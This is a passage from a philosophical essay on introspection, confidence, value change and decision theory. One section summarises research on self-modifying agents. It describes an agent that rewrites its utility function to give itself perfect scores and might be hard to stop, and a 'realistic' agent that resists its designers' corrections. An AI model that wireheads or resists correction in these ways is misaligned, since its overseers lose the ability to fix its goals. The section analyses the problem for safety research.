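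An association like this could arise even if the evidence for a choice had no effect on confidence. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, tested for an effect by electrically stimulating motion-sensitive parts of the visual cortex in two monkeys. On half the trials at each of 63 sites, they stimulated neurons that preferred one direction, say right. Earlier work had shown that this makes monkeys answer "right" more often.

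Overall, stimulation made the monkeys take the sure bet slightly less often, whereas they should have taken it more often if it had merely confused them. Stimulation made them less likely to take the sure bet when the dots moved right and more likely to when the dots moved left, as if they had seen more rightward motion. Across sites, the shift in their choices correlated strongly with the shift in their bets (r = 0.87).

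Fetsch and colleagues then fitted an accumulation model in which a monkey takes the sure bet if the log odds of being correct fall below a set level. The fitted level was 0.609, or about a 65% chance of being correct if the logarithm is natural. They estimated from the bets alone that stimulation was like adding about 11 percentage points of motion strength. They used this estimate to predict how stimulation would change the choices, and the predictions fitted well without any change to the rule that turned evidence into confidence.

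Two further experiments support this reading. In one, a current about ten times stronger activated neurons with many different preferences. The monkeys became less accurate and used the sure bet on 49% of trials instead of 45%, so the bets could reveal a general loss of confidence. In the other, adding real motion to the display shifted choices and bets together, much as weak stimulation had. A later study, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence, but only transiently*, used light to suppress similar neurons. This again affected both choices and bets, though the effects faded.

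This is good evidence that sensory signals in the visual cortex contribute to both choice and confidence. But the monkeys' confidence was a readiness to bet, so the experiment does not show whether a person's *report* draws on the same signals. Fetsch and colleagues also acknowledge that choice and confidence dissociate in various other settings.

### A probability or something cruder

A signal can rise and fall with confidence without being a probability. In the earlier example of bounded evidence accumulation, a person answers "right" when her total reaches +6, whether the motion was easy or hard to judge. If her confidence were just this total, she would be about equally sure of all her answers. To estimate the probability that she is correct, she needs other information, such as how long the total took to reach +6. Reaching it quickly usually means the motion was strong.

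Many models add a second total for the other answer, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. Confidence then depends on how far behind the losing total is. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, tested this by reanalysing recordings of 54 to 203 neurons at once in two monkeys. They trained a decoder to take LIP activity from a tenth of a second shortly before the monkey moved its eyes and estimate the probability that its choice was correct. Contrary to these models, the neurons carried more information about accuracy when the monkey chose the answer they supported than when it chose the other one.

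The average activity of the winning neurons was about the same before every choice, so the information had to be in the differences between neurons. For example, two neurons might fire 30 and 10 times a second before an easy choice, and 10 and 30 times before a hard one. The average is 20 both times, but comparing the two rates shows which choice was easy. In the recordings, some neurons fired more when the motion was strong, and others fired more when the decision had taken longer.

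Given one correct choice and one error, the decoder assigned a higher probability to the correct choice 72% of the time. Like human confidence ratings, its estimates were higher for strong motion and quick answers and, for a given response time, higher when the answer was correct. In older recordings, where one direction was more common than the other, the estimates were higher when the monkey chose the more common direction. A good estimate of the probability of being correct should take this imbalance into account, and a signal that tracked only the strength of the motion would not.

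But Zylberberg and Shadlen trained the decoder to produce probabilities, so its output doesn't show that the brain produces them. The neurons may carry two cruder quantities, motion strength and elapsed time, and the monkeys may never combine them. The monkeys could not report or bet on their confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge this limitation and the possibility that the signal reflects how much reward the monkeys expected.

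When people judge their confidence, they tend to give more weight to evidence for the answer they chose than to evidence against it, which might suggest that confidence reflects a signal cruder than an estimate of probability. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* explains such biases differently, using neural networks that learned to predict whether their own answers were correct. The networks developed human-like biases because their predictions suited the images they had trained on. A person might similarly estimate probabilities well in everyday life but look biased when an experimenter shows her artificial displays. She also has to turn her estimate into a number to report it, and if she uses the scale badly, she could be poorly calibrated even if she is sensitive to her errors.

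### Credences about credences

If people can be wrong about their credences, they can also be unsure of them. Marta might wonder whether she is really at 0.9 or only at 0.7. Philosophers have proposed a principle for such cases, where A is a proposition and P gives the person's credences:

P(A, given that P(A) = x) = x

Under this principle, a person should be x sure of A on the assumption that her credence in A is x. Suppose Marta thinks her credence that the start-up will survive is equally likely to be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If she follows the principle, her actual credence is the average, 0.8, though she is not sure that it is. If she had considered only 0.7 and 0.9, and thought them equally likely, the average would still be 0.8, a value she had ruled out. She could therefore satisfy the principle and still be certain, falsely, that her credence is either 0.7 or 0.9.

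The principle isn't a law of probability, and Marta might have reason to violate it. Perhaps she knows that when she is 90% sure of something, it happens only 70% of the time. Then, on the assumption that her credence is 0.9, she should be only 0.7 sure that the start-up will survive. She should lower her credence to account for her overconfidence, but defending the principle this way makes it an ideal for people who have already corrected their biases.

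A stronger version of the principle causes problems even for ideal reasoners. Let π be a complete list of someone's credences, including her credences about her credences. The stronger version requires her credence in any proposition A, given that her credences are π, to be π(A). If A is the proposition "my credences are π", she must be certain of A given that her credences are π, so π(A) has to be 1. This excludes anyone with the slightest doubt about her own credences. Adam Elga (2013), writing about the credences it would be *rational* to have, suggested replacing π(A) with π(A, given that π is the right list). A reasoner can follow the revised version and still have doubts.

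### Williamson's argument

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that some doubt of this kind is unavoidable. His example is a person who feels cold at dawn and no longer feels cold by noon, but warms up so slowly that she can't notice the change from one moment to the next. A similar argument applies to credences. Suppose that over an afternoon, increasingly worrying accounts reduce Marta's credence in the start-up from 0.9 to 0.5 in tiny steps, and she keeps asking herself whether it is still at least 0.7.

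1. Assume that whenever her credence is at least 0.7, she knows that it is.
2. If she knows this at one moment, her credence must still be at least 0.7 at the next. Otherwise she would be almost equally confident a moment later, when she was wrong, and her earlier belief would have been too unreliable to count as knowledge.
3. At the start her credence is 0.9, so by 1 she knows that it is at least 0.7. By 2 it is at least 0.7 a moment later, and so by 1 she knows that too.
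4. Repeating these steps, we conclude that her credence is at least 0.7 at the end of the afternoon. But by then it is 0.5.

Williamson would reject the first assumption, because at some point her credence is at least 0.7 and she isn't in a position to know it. She can still usually be right about her credences. At 0.9 she can easily know that she is above 0.7, and the difficulty arises only when her credence is close to 0.7.

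Selim Berker (2008) objected to the second step. If being in a state partly consists in believing that one is in it, the belief could end exactly when the state does, so the person would never be confidently wrong. This is somewhat plausible for feeling cold but much less so for a credence, at least if Ramsey is right, because a disposition to act can shift slightly without a matching shift in what the person believes about it. The argument he criticized also depends on gradual change, so it poses less of a problem for knowing that one has decided, if decisions are abrupt.

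### Logical induction

An idealised reasoner can nevertheless come to know its own probabilities very well. Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and colleagues proved this in *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The reasoner works like a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each statement it considers, and the share pays 1 if the statement is true. These prices are its credences. The only requirement is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

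Some of the statements are about the market's own prices. Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 0.7 every day but charges only 0.4 for a share in "today's price for that statement is between 0.6 and 0.8". A trader could buy this share every day and make unlimited profits, because the claim is true and a calculation can confirm it. The condition rules this out, so such mistakes must disappear over time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner becomes nearly certain of the right answer about whether a price lies in a given range, except when the price is within a small margin of either end. The margin and the remaining doubt both shrink toward zero over time.

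Self-referential statements make the margin necessary. Let L be the statement "today's price for L is below 0.5". If the price is 0.3, then L is true and the price should be close to 1. If the price is 0.8, then L is false and the price should be close to 0. A reasoner that always knew its exact prices would have no stable price for L. In a logical inductor, the price approaches 0.5, and the reasoner remains unsure which side of 0.5 the price is on. Williamson also found ignorance near a boundary, but he attributed it to people's limited ability to notice small changes.

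Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the reasoner comes to trust its own future probabilities. Conditional on its future probability for a statement being above x, its present probability for that statement is at least about x. This resembles the principle about one's own credences, but it relates present probabilities to future ones and holds only approximately.

The reasoner doesn't have introspective access in the sense that concerns Marta. It learns about its prices the same way it learns about any other calculation, and a second reasoner could learn the same facts about the first. The theorems also describe only the long run and give no bound on how long the errors take to become small, and the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is far too slow to use.

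## Which comes first, the decision or the change in what the agent values?

Marta's choice depends on her utility function as well as her credences, and her utility function can also change. Suppose she tells her friend on Friday, "Since I decided, I care less about the money." If she is right, her decision came before a change in her utility function (a utility-change event). But perhaps she stopped caring about the money on Monday and chose the start-up for that reason.

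A decision and a change in value can be related in three ways:

- *The change causes the decision.* Marta spends Monday with the start-up's engineers, comes to care more about interesting work and takes the job because of that.
- *The decision causes the change.* She takes the job, keeps thinking about how interesting it will be and gradually minds the lower salary less.
- *Something else causes both.* A quarrel with her father, who has always pushed her toward safe jobs, makes her settle on the start-up and also makes her care less about security.

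When something else causes both, either can come first, so the order alone won't reveal how they are related. An investigator who could intervene in Marta's brain would learn more:

| | Block the change: does she still choose the start-up? | Prevent the decision: do her values still change? |
|---|---|---|
| The change causes the decision | no | yes |
| The decision causes the change | yes | no |
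| Something else causes both | yes | yes |

These tests can mislead if Marta would have taken the start-up job on her old values too. Blocking the change in her values would then make no difference to her choice, even if the change in fact caused it.

### The same start and the same end

Suppose someone values two options, A and B, at 6 and 5. At second 2 she chooses A, and by the end she values them at 8 and 4. Her values might have changed at second 1 or at second 3:

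| Second | Change first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A = 6, B = 5 | A = 6, B = 5 |
| 1 | values change to 8 and 4 | A = 6, B = 5 |
| 2 | she chooses A | she chooses A |
| 3 | A = 8, B = 4 | values change to 8 and 4 |

Her choice and her values at the start and end are the same in both columns, so we can't use them to tell which column is right. Suppose we ask her when she decided and she correctly answers "at second 2". We know only that such reports can be wrong by up to 1.5 seconds, so as far as we can tell, she could have decided at any time between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds.

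Even finding the exact time of the change in her brain wouldn't show whether she decided before or after it, because her report fits both orders. If the change came at 1 second, she could have decided before it, at 0.7 seconds, or after it, at 2 seconds. If it came at 3 seconds, she could have decided at 2 seconds or at 3.4.

We can be sure of the order only if the gap between the two reported or measured times is larger than the largest possible errors in both added together. If 1.5 seconds is instead the standard deviation of a random, normally distributed error, about a quarter of reports would put events one second apart in the wrong order. Averaging many reports would reduce the error, but Marta chooses her first job at the start-up only once.

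Knowing which came first would not establish whether the change caused the decision. She valued A more than B from the beginning, so a change at second 1 may have made no difference to her choice. If she had initially valued A at 5 and B at 6, we would have better reason to think the change led her to choose A.

### Do people come to prefer what they choose?

Most experiments on this question compare people's ratings before and after a choice. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. The chosen item tended to go up and the rejected one to go down. Psychologists call this spreading, and measure it as

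spread = (chosen − rejected, second rating) − (chosen − rejected, first rating)

In the example above, the spread is (8 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 3.

Dozens of later experiments found the same thing, and psychologists usually explained it with one of two theories, both of which put the decision before the change in preferences. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about the good points of the item they rejected, and they change their preferences to ease the discomfort. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose.

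Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that Brehm's design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. They imagine Jane and John, who both rank one item seventh out of fifteen and another ninth. Jane then chooses her seventh-ranked item, while John chooses his ninth, as about a quarter of people do in these experiments. John probably never liked the seventh item as much as his ranking suggested, so he is likely to rank the ninth item higher the second time, whether or not choosing it affected him.

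Suppose a large group of people all rate A and B at 5, but half of them really value A at 6 and B at 4, and the other half the reverse. Three-quarters of the group choose the option they really value more. If everyone's second ratings are accurate, three-quarters of the group will rate the chosen option 2 points higher than the other, and the rest will rate it 2 points lower. The average spread is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, although nobody's values have changed.

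Chen and Risen apply similar reasoning to an experiment with four-year-olds by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom (2007). Each child chose sticker A over sticker B, then chose between B and a third sticker, C, having earlier rated all three equally. Only 37% took B, compared with 53% of children who had received A at random instead of choosing it. Rejecting B seems to have made the children like it less.

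But suppose each child already had a slight order of preference among A, B and C. Of the six possible orders, three put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. Two of those three put C above B, so we should expect only about a third of the children who chose A to take B over C, which is close to what happened. For the children who received A at random, all six orders remain possible, and half of those orders put B above C.

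Chen and Risen also ran experiments in which some people gave both sets of evaluations *before* they chose. These people still showed spreading, which their later choice could not have caused.

Their paper includes a proof that spreading must be positive on average if ratings and choices are both imperfect guides to fixed preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this theorem is false as stated. The proof assumes that if people rate A 2 points above B the first time, they will do so on average the second time. But when the first gap is 2 points, chance has often exaggerated it. Suppose people first rate A at 7 and B at 5, while their real values are 6.5 and 5.5, and 90% choose A. If their second ratings are accurate, the average spread is 0.9 × (1 − 2) + 0.1 × (−1 + 2) = −0.8, which is negative even though their preferences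 stayed fixed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that Brehm's design is flawed, and they mention a simulation by Keise Izuma and Kou Murayama (2013) in which artificial participants with fixed preferences showed positive spreading. But since the design needn't always err in that direction, they think the consistently positive results of older experiments are still some evidence that choosing changes preferences. They seem to give those results too much weight, because they themselves prove that the theorem holds when the first ratings are equal, and experimenters usually pick items that people rated equally or nearly so.

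Better evidence comes from two experiments, described by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in which chance determines which item counts as chosen. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) led people to believe that they had made certain choices, when the experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2012) picked two items at random. They paired one with something the person liked much less, so that the person would almost certainly choose it, and the other with something the person liked much more, so that the person would almost certainly reject it. In both experiments, people's evaluations still moved toward what they had chosen or thought they had chosen. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) and *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* also respond to Chen and Risen's criticism, and both reach the conclusions stated in their titles.

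Sharot's participants hadn't really made the choices that changed their evaluations. Choice blindness is a more striking example, because people make a real choice and then come to believe they made the opposite one. Vogel reports that they may change their preferences to match the false choice without being aware of it, even on moral and political questions. Chen and Risen's objection has less force here, since the real choice suggests that people preferred the option they now think they rejected. Some people would switch the second time anyway because their choices are noisy, so the results should be compared with trials in which no choices were swapped.

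In these cases, the change in value seems to depend on what people believe they decided. This fits Bem's theory and also Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves. It complicates any attempt to find a decision by looking for the change in value that follows it. If Marta came to believe, wrongly, that she had settled on the start-up, she might begin to care less about money before she had decided anything.

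### Changes during deliberation

People's values might also change while they are deciding, as Voigt, Murawski and colleagues (2019) argue in *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences*. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes during hard choices, which were between options of similar value. Activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes during these choices predicted how people's preferences would later change. How long people looked at each option predicted both their choices and the later changes.

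These results suggest that at least some causes of the change were present before the choice. It is less clear that the change itself had already happened, because people gave their new ratings afterwards and activity that predicts a change can come well before it. Looking longer at one option might also cause a person to choose it and, separately, to like it more, in which case the choice and the change have a common cause.

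In *Choosing What We Like vs Liking What We Choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) propose that people refine their estimates of each option's value while they deliberate. Someone choosing between two similar snacks might remember that one of them gets stuck in her teeth. If so, people should change their ratings more when they were unsure of the first ones, and they should be more confident in a choice when their ratings of the two options moved further apart. Both predictions held in an experiment with foods. But Lee and Daunizeau also measured preferences only before and after each choice. To see the order directly, an experimenter could interrupt people at unpredictable moments, ask how much they value each option and check whether they have settled on one.

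A change in a rating may not be a change in a utility function. Marta initially valued the start-up job at 76, based on a credence of 0.7 that the company would survive. Suppose she now values it at 83. Her credence may have risen to about 0.79, or she may now value a job at a surviving start-up at 110 instead of 100. Only the second would be a utility-change event. Similarly, the person who remembers that a snack sticks to her teeth has learned or recalled a fact about the snack, but she may care about the same things as before. Even good evidence that ratings change before a choice therefore doesn't settle whether values change before it too.

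It would help to know from brain activity when a value changed. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2015), in *Updating our selves*, suggest that patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex probably represent people's values, and that new information changes these patterns much as it changes other beliefs. They admit that a precise account of how this happens may be many years away.

### Deciding what to value

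The people in these experiments didn't set out to change their values, but Marta might. Suppose she comes to think that she worries about money mainly because her parents did, and decides to care about it less. This is a higher-order decision, which is a decision about what to value or how to decide.

Such decisions are central to Ku's theory of what people ought to value. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one her brain's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and avoided "unrelated distortions of value". A change in Marta's values is rational if it results from her satisfying her own criteria for what to value and how to decide. Ku counts a change with any other cause, such as noise, biases or mere associations, as a distortion.

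By this standard, most of the changes that Brehm and his successors looked for would be distortions. If Marta cares less about money only because she has taken a job that pays less, her criteria did not lead to the change. The change would not be a distortion if one of her criteria were to stop dwelling on options she has rejected.

A commenter asked Ku how to tell a distortion from a value, since what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste. The commenter added that much of what makes people unique may lie in their distortions. Ku answered that the person's own criteria determine which is which. The theory doesn't specify those criteria, though Ku suspects that most people's amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until they fit together. A criterion isn't a distortion just because other criteria outweigh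 it, and Ku compares such a criterion to a reason that gets overruled.

In real life, several causes usually act at once. A critic in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* pointed out that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are playing. Ku agreed, and said reasoning is only one influence on what people value. Marta may have good reasons to care less about money and also want to impress friends who look down on it. Ku's solution, described in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, is to consider many ways her thinking could continue from here and give more weight to those that better satisfy her own criteria with less distortion. A distorted change in her actual values therefore needn't count for much.

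Ku's introductions to the project don't state when any of this has to happen. The conditions below are a reconstruction of what the account seems to need for a change in value to count as the result of a higher-order decision, and Ku's code may treat timing differently:

1. The agent has the criteria before she makes the decision.
2. The change in her values comes after the decision.
3. The decision causes the change.

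Without condition 1, someone could justify a decision by a criterion she adopted in making it. For example, she could decide to value obedience above everything, adopt "value whatever makes you obedient" as a criterion at the same moment, and count as having satisfied her criteria.

Condition 2 rules out cases where the agent merely approves of a change that has already happened. Suppose the earlier table shows how much Marta values interesting work (A) and money (B), and the choice at second 2 is her decision to value them at 8 and 4. Only a change at second 3 could result from her decision. If her values changed at second 1, she only approved of the change afterwards. Her approval may still matter. If she would have gone back to her old values had she disapproved, her criteria explain why she *keeps* the new ones, but not how she got them.

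People often decide to care less about something and find that they still care, which suggests that the decision and the change are usually separate. One might still object that deciding to care less about money just *is* starting to care less about it. Mele holds something similar about ordinary decisions, where the intention arises in the act of deciding and not after it. If the objection is right, the decision and the change happen together, and condition 2 should require only that the change doesn't come first. Condition 3 would also need rewording, since an event doesn't cause itself.

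### The drug

Suppose Marta decides at second 2 to value interesting work at 8 and money at 4. Unknown to her, someone has drugged her coffee, and at second 3 the drug gives her exactly those values. It would have done so no matter what she had decided.

Her criteria came before her decision, and the change she chose came after it. But the drug produced that change, not her decision, so the right order is not enough. Her report of what happened would also be misleading. "I decided to care less about money, and now I do" would be true, but listeners would take her to mean that she cares less because she decided to.

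Condition 3 excludes this case but allows another that seems almost as bad. Suppose Marta's decision makes her so nervous that she grabs the wrong cup, and the drug in that cup happens to give her the values she chose. This time her decision did cause the change, and the result still seems to be luck. What is missing is a connection between *what* she decided and what happened. If she had decided on 7 and 5 instead, she would have been just as nervous and would still have ended up with 8 and 4. So the account seems to need a further condition:

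4. If she had decided on different values, her values would have changed differently.

Suppose Marta knows about the drug, decides to change her values and takes the dose that will produce the ones she has chosen. All four conditions hold. On Ku's account, this would seem to be a rational change, even though the method is artificial. Some philosophers of autonomy would probably agree. Niker and colleagues describe the view that people are self-governing only if they acquired their values without bypassing their capacity for critical reflection. The drug in Marta's coffee bypassed that capacity completely, but here she reflects before she takes the dose.

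Niker and colleagues argue that self-governing people must also be able to revise their values in the light of new experience. They borrow the example of Pat, a seventy-year-old who believes that children flourish only if their parents are married. His son's children are flourishing although their parents aren't married. Nobody has manipulated Pat, and his values are consistent with one another, but he fails to notice that this experience conflicts with what he expected, treat it as relevant and reconsider. If Marta's drug also made her unable ever to reconsider how much money matters, she would be in a similar position, even though she had chosen her new values freely.

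Pat's case also raises a difficulty for the timing conditions. Suppose he does change his mind, slowly, over years of visiting his grandchildren, without ever deciding to. If he has always thought that people should learn from experience, the change satisfies his criteria, and it would be odd to call it a distortion. But no decision event came before it. The timing conditions apply only to changes that people decide on, which may be a small minority of the good ones.

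### Agents that can rewrite their utility function

Artificial agents might one day change their values by editing their own code. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), people who picture an artificial intelligence as a rational agent often assume it will never choose an action that changes its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether this is true depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

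In their model, the agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it picks the utility function that it will have at the next step, which may be the one it has already. The decision therefore always comes before the change and causes it. The agent's aim is to maximise a discounted sum,

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u₁ is the utility of the next step, u₂ that of the step after, and so on. Each is between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

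Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets utility from legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns an average of 0.6 a step if it goes on playing properly. If it enters the command, it no longer has any reason to play well, and it will earn only 0.1 a step by the original standard. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating the command:

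| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Who it assumes will choose its later moves | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the later one | makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the present one | its changed self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because its new utility function will give a perfect score to everything that happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent cannot score any plan higher than giving itself a utility function of this kind. In the worst case, it would afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and might be hard to stop.

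The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks that the command would change how it plays. It expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it is indifferent and might enter the command for no reason. The realistic agent predicts that its changed self would play badly, so it refuses to enter the command.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had also concluded that an agent of this general sort won't change its utility function. But Hibbard assumed that the agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement, and under that assumption even the ignorant agent wouldn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues let agents break ties in any way. They prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the *original* utility function. The agent may still make harmless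 changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later version could be disposed to act badly in circumstances that never arise.

All three agents meet conditions 2, 3 and 4 of the reconstruction, because in the model they choose their next utility function and then get it. The hedonistic agent fails condition 1, because it acquires the utility function that makes the command look good only by entering the command. The realistic agent and the agent in Ku's account, as reconstructed here, avoid this by judging a change by standards they already have.

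Judging by present standards also causes problems. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because by its present standards its later versions would pursue the wrong goals.

Marta would face the same obstacle if her present concern for money were her only standard. She would expect a future self who cared less about money to earn less of it, so she would refuse to change. She can decide to care less about money only if she has some other standard to judge by, such as wanting her values to fit together or not wanting to have inherited her parents' worries. Ku's account gives her higher-order criteria of this kind, whereas the realistic agent has only the utility function it would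 be replacing.

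## How does knowing one's own decision affect the decision?

The realistic agent refused to rewrite its utility function because it predicted how it would play chess afterwards. People also predict their own choices, sometimes while still making them, and the prediction can change the choice. In a self-modelling agent, one whose model of the world includes its own states and choices, a belief about a decision can come before the decision and help cause it. Most accounts of introspection assume that the decision comes first and the belief follows.

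### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) discusses a version in which Death goes by a book written weeks in advance, based on very reliable predictions of where people will be.

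Put Marta in the man's place, and suppose the predictions are perfect. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0 and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Since she trusts the predictions, p is also her credence that Death is waiting there. She survives only in the city where Death isn't, so the options are worth:

- Damascus: 10p
- Aleppo: 10(1 − p) − 1

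Damascus and Aleppo are worth the same to Marta when p, her confidence that she will go to Aleppo, is 0.45. Suppose she introspects and finds that p is 0.6. Damascus is then worth 6 and Aleppo 3, so she starts to favour Damascus. When she notices this, she becomes less confident that she will go to Aleppo. If p drops to 0.3, Damascus is worth 3 and Aleppo 6, so she favours Aleppo again.

What happens next depends on how strongly she reacts. Suppose that at each step she changes p by k times the advantage of Aleppo over Damascus, which is 9 − 20p:

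| Step | p if k = 0.03 | p if k = 0.08 | p if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

With the weakest reaction, p moves smoothly toward 0.45. With the middle one, it overshoots each time but still gets there, and with the strongest, it swings between 0.6 and 0.3 forever. Brian Skyrms developed the theory of deliberation as this kind of process. Armendt explains that deliberation will reach a stable point under plausible conditions, for instance if the agent's reactions weaken over time.

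Marta also has to read her credence correctly. If p is 0.4, Aleppo is worth 5 and Damascus 4. If she misreads p as 0.6, she will lean toward Damascus, which is the wrong city by her own standards.

At 0.45, each city is worth 4.5 and Marta has no reason to change her credence further. But she still has to break the tie, and only that would be a decision event. An experimenter who could follow p in her brain would see it level off and might easily mistake this for the decision.

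Breaking the tie also brings the problem back, because if Marta picks Aleppo and knows it, p is close to 1, which makes Aleppo worth about −1 and Damascus about 10. Schwarz objects that Skyrms's model becomes implausible when someone can predict what an undecided person will end up doing, as Death can here. Marta could toss a fair coin that Death couldn't predict, which would give her an even chance of surviving and an average payoff of 4.5. But this adds an option to the original problem, and Armendt mentions a version in which Death hunts down anyone who randomises.

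These calculations follow causal decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what it would bring about. Marta can't change what is in Death's book, so the theory uses her present credence about it for both cities. In evidential decision theory, an act's value is instead how good it would be to *learn* that she had done it. If she learned that she had gone to Aleppo, she would conclude that Death was there, so Aleppo is worth −1 and Damascus 0. She should stay and save herself the journey. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends a third view, functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if selecting the output of its own decision procedure. Since Death has predicted that output, this also favours staying. Neither evidential nor functional decision theory uses p here, so the swings are a problem only for an agent that reasons causally.

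### Learning about one's brain from one's inclinations

In an example by Andy Egan (2007), Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. She is a good shot, but a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she will miss if and only if she has the lesion, and that her credence in having it is 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is her credence that she will shoot. At first q is 0.1, so she is 26% sure that she has the lesion, and shooting has an expected value of 4.8. But if that positive value makes her 90% sure that she will shoot, she becomes 74% sure of the lesion, and the expected value of shooting falls to −4.8.

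Egan thinks causal decision theory wrongly implies that Mary should shoot. Armendt replies that it implies this only given her initial beliefs. A person should act on the beliefs she has when she acts, and by then Mary's include what she learned from noticing her own preference. This is a good reply, but it makes the right choice depend on whether she noticed that preference.

Evidential decision theory has a different problem, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. Suppose the infection makes people fonder of cats. (Researchers once thought so, but the finding may not have held up.) Marta meets a cat that she knows is free of the parasite. Petting it is worth 1 to her, and not being infected is worth 100. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she is infected, but would raise that to 20% if she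 saw herself pet the cat. By evidential decision theory, petting the cat is worth 0.8 × 100 + 1 = 81 and leaving it alone is worth at least 90. So according to the theory she should leave it alone, even though petting it can't infect her.

The tickle defence says that she would already have the bad news. Before she moves, Marta notices an impulse to pet the cat, a "tickle", and this alone makes her 20% sure that she is infected. Petting the cat then tells her nothing more:

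P(infected, given the impulse and petting) = P(infected, given the impulse)

Petting is now worth 81 and leaving the cat alone 80, so she should pet it under evidential decision theory as well as causal decision theory.

Not everyone feels an impulse before acting, as Mele's wrist flexes showed. Ellery Eells argued that rational agents don't need one, because knowing their own beliefs and desires does the same job. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the argument, which for Marta goes roughly like this:

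1. The parasite can make a rational person pet the cat only by giving her beliefs and desires that make petting seem best.
2. *She knows what her beliefs and desires are.*
3. So she already has any evidence about the parasite that petting the cat would give her.
4. So evidential decision theory recommends the same act as causal decision theory.

Premise 2 is the one about introspection. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells as making his result conditional on the decision maker monitoring his own deliberation properly.

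People often don't meet this condition, as the stockings study showed. In Marta's case, a small inaccuracy is enough. Petting the cat is worth only 1, and so is each percentage point of credence that she is free of the parasite. So if her credence that she is infected would still be more than one point higher if she petted the cat than if she didn't, then according to evidential decision theory she should leave it alone.

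David Lewis made the general objection in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought a theory of decision should also give the right advice to people who lack it. A defender could tell Marta to introspect more carefully before she chooses. But if Carruthers is right that people learn about their decisions only by interpreting themselves, that won't help, because petting the cat might be her best evidence of what she wanted.

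Skyrms found that the defence can fail even for agents who come to know themselves perfectly. His argument uses Newcomb's problem, in which Marta can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If her choice would make her 90% sure of what he had predicted, taking one box has an evidential value of $900,000 and taking both has a value of $101,000. Under causal decision theory, she should take both, because this gets her $1,000 more whatever is in the closed box.

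Let g be the probability of the million if Marta takes one box minus its probability if she takes both. According to evidential decision theory, taking one box is better by $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, so the options are equal when g is 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the more certain Marta becomes of her choice, the more fully she knows her own reasons, so that g shrinks toward zero. While she is undecided, g is large and she leans toward one box. As she grows more certain that she will take one box, g falls, and when it reaches 0.001, one box is no longer better. She can therefore get stuck just short of certainty, although the defence was supposed to lead her to take both.

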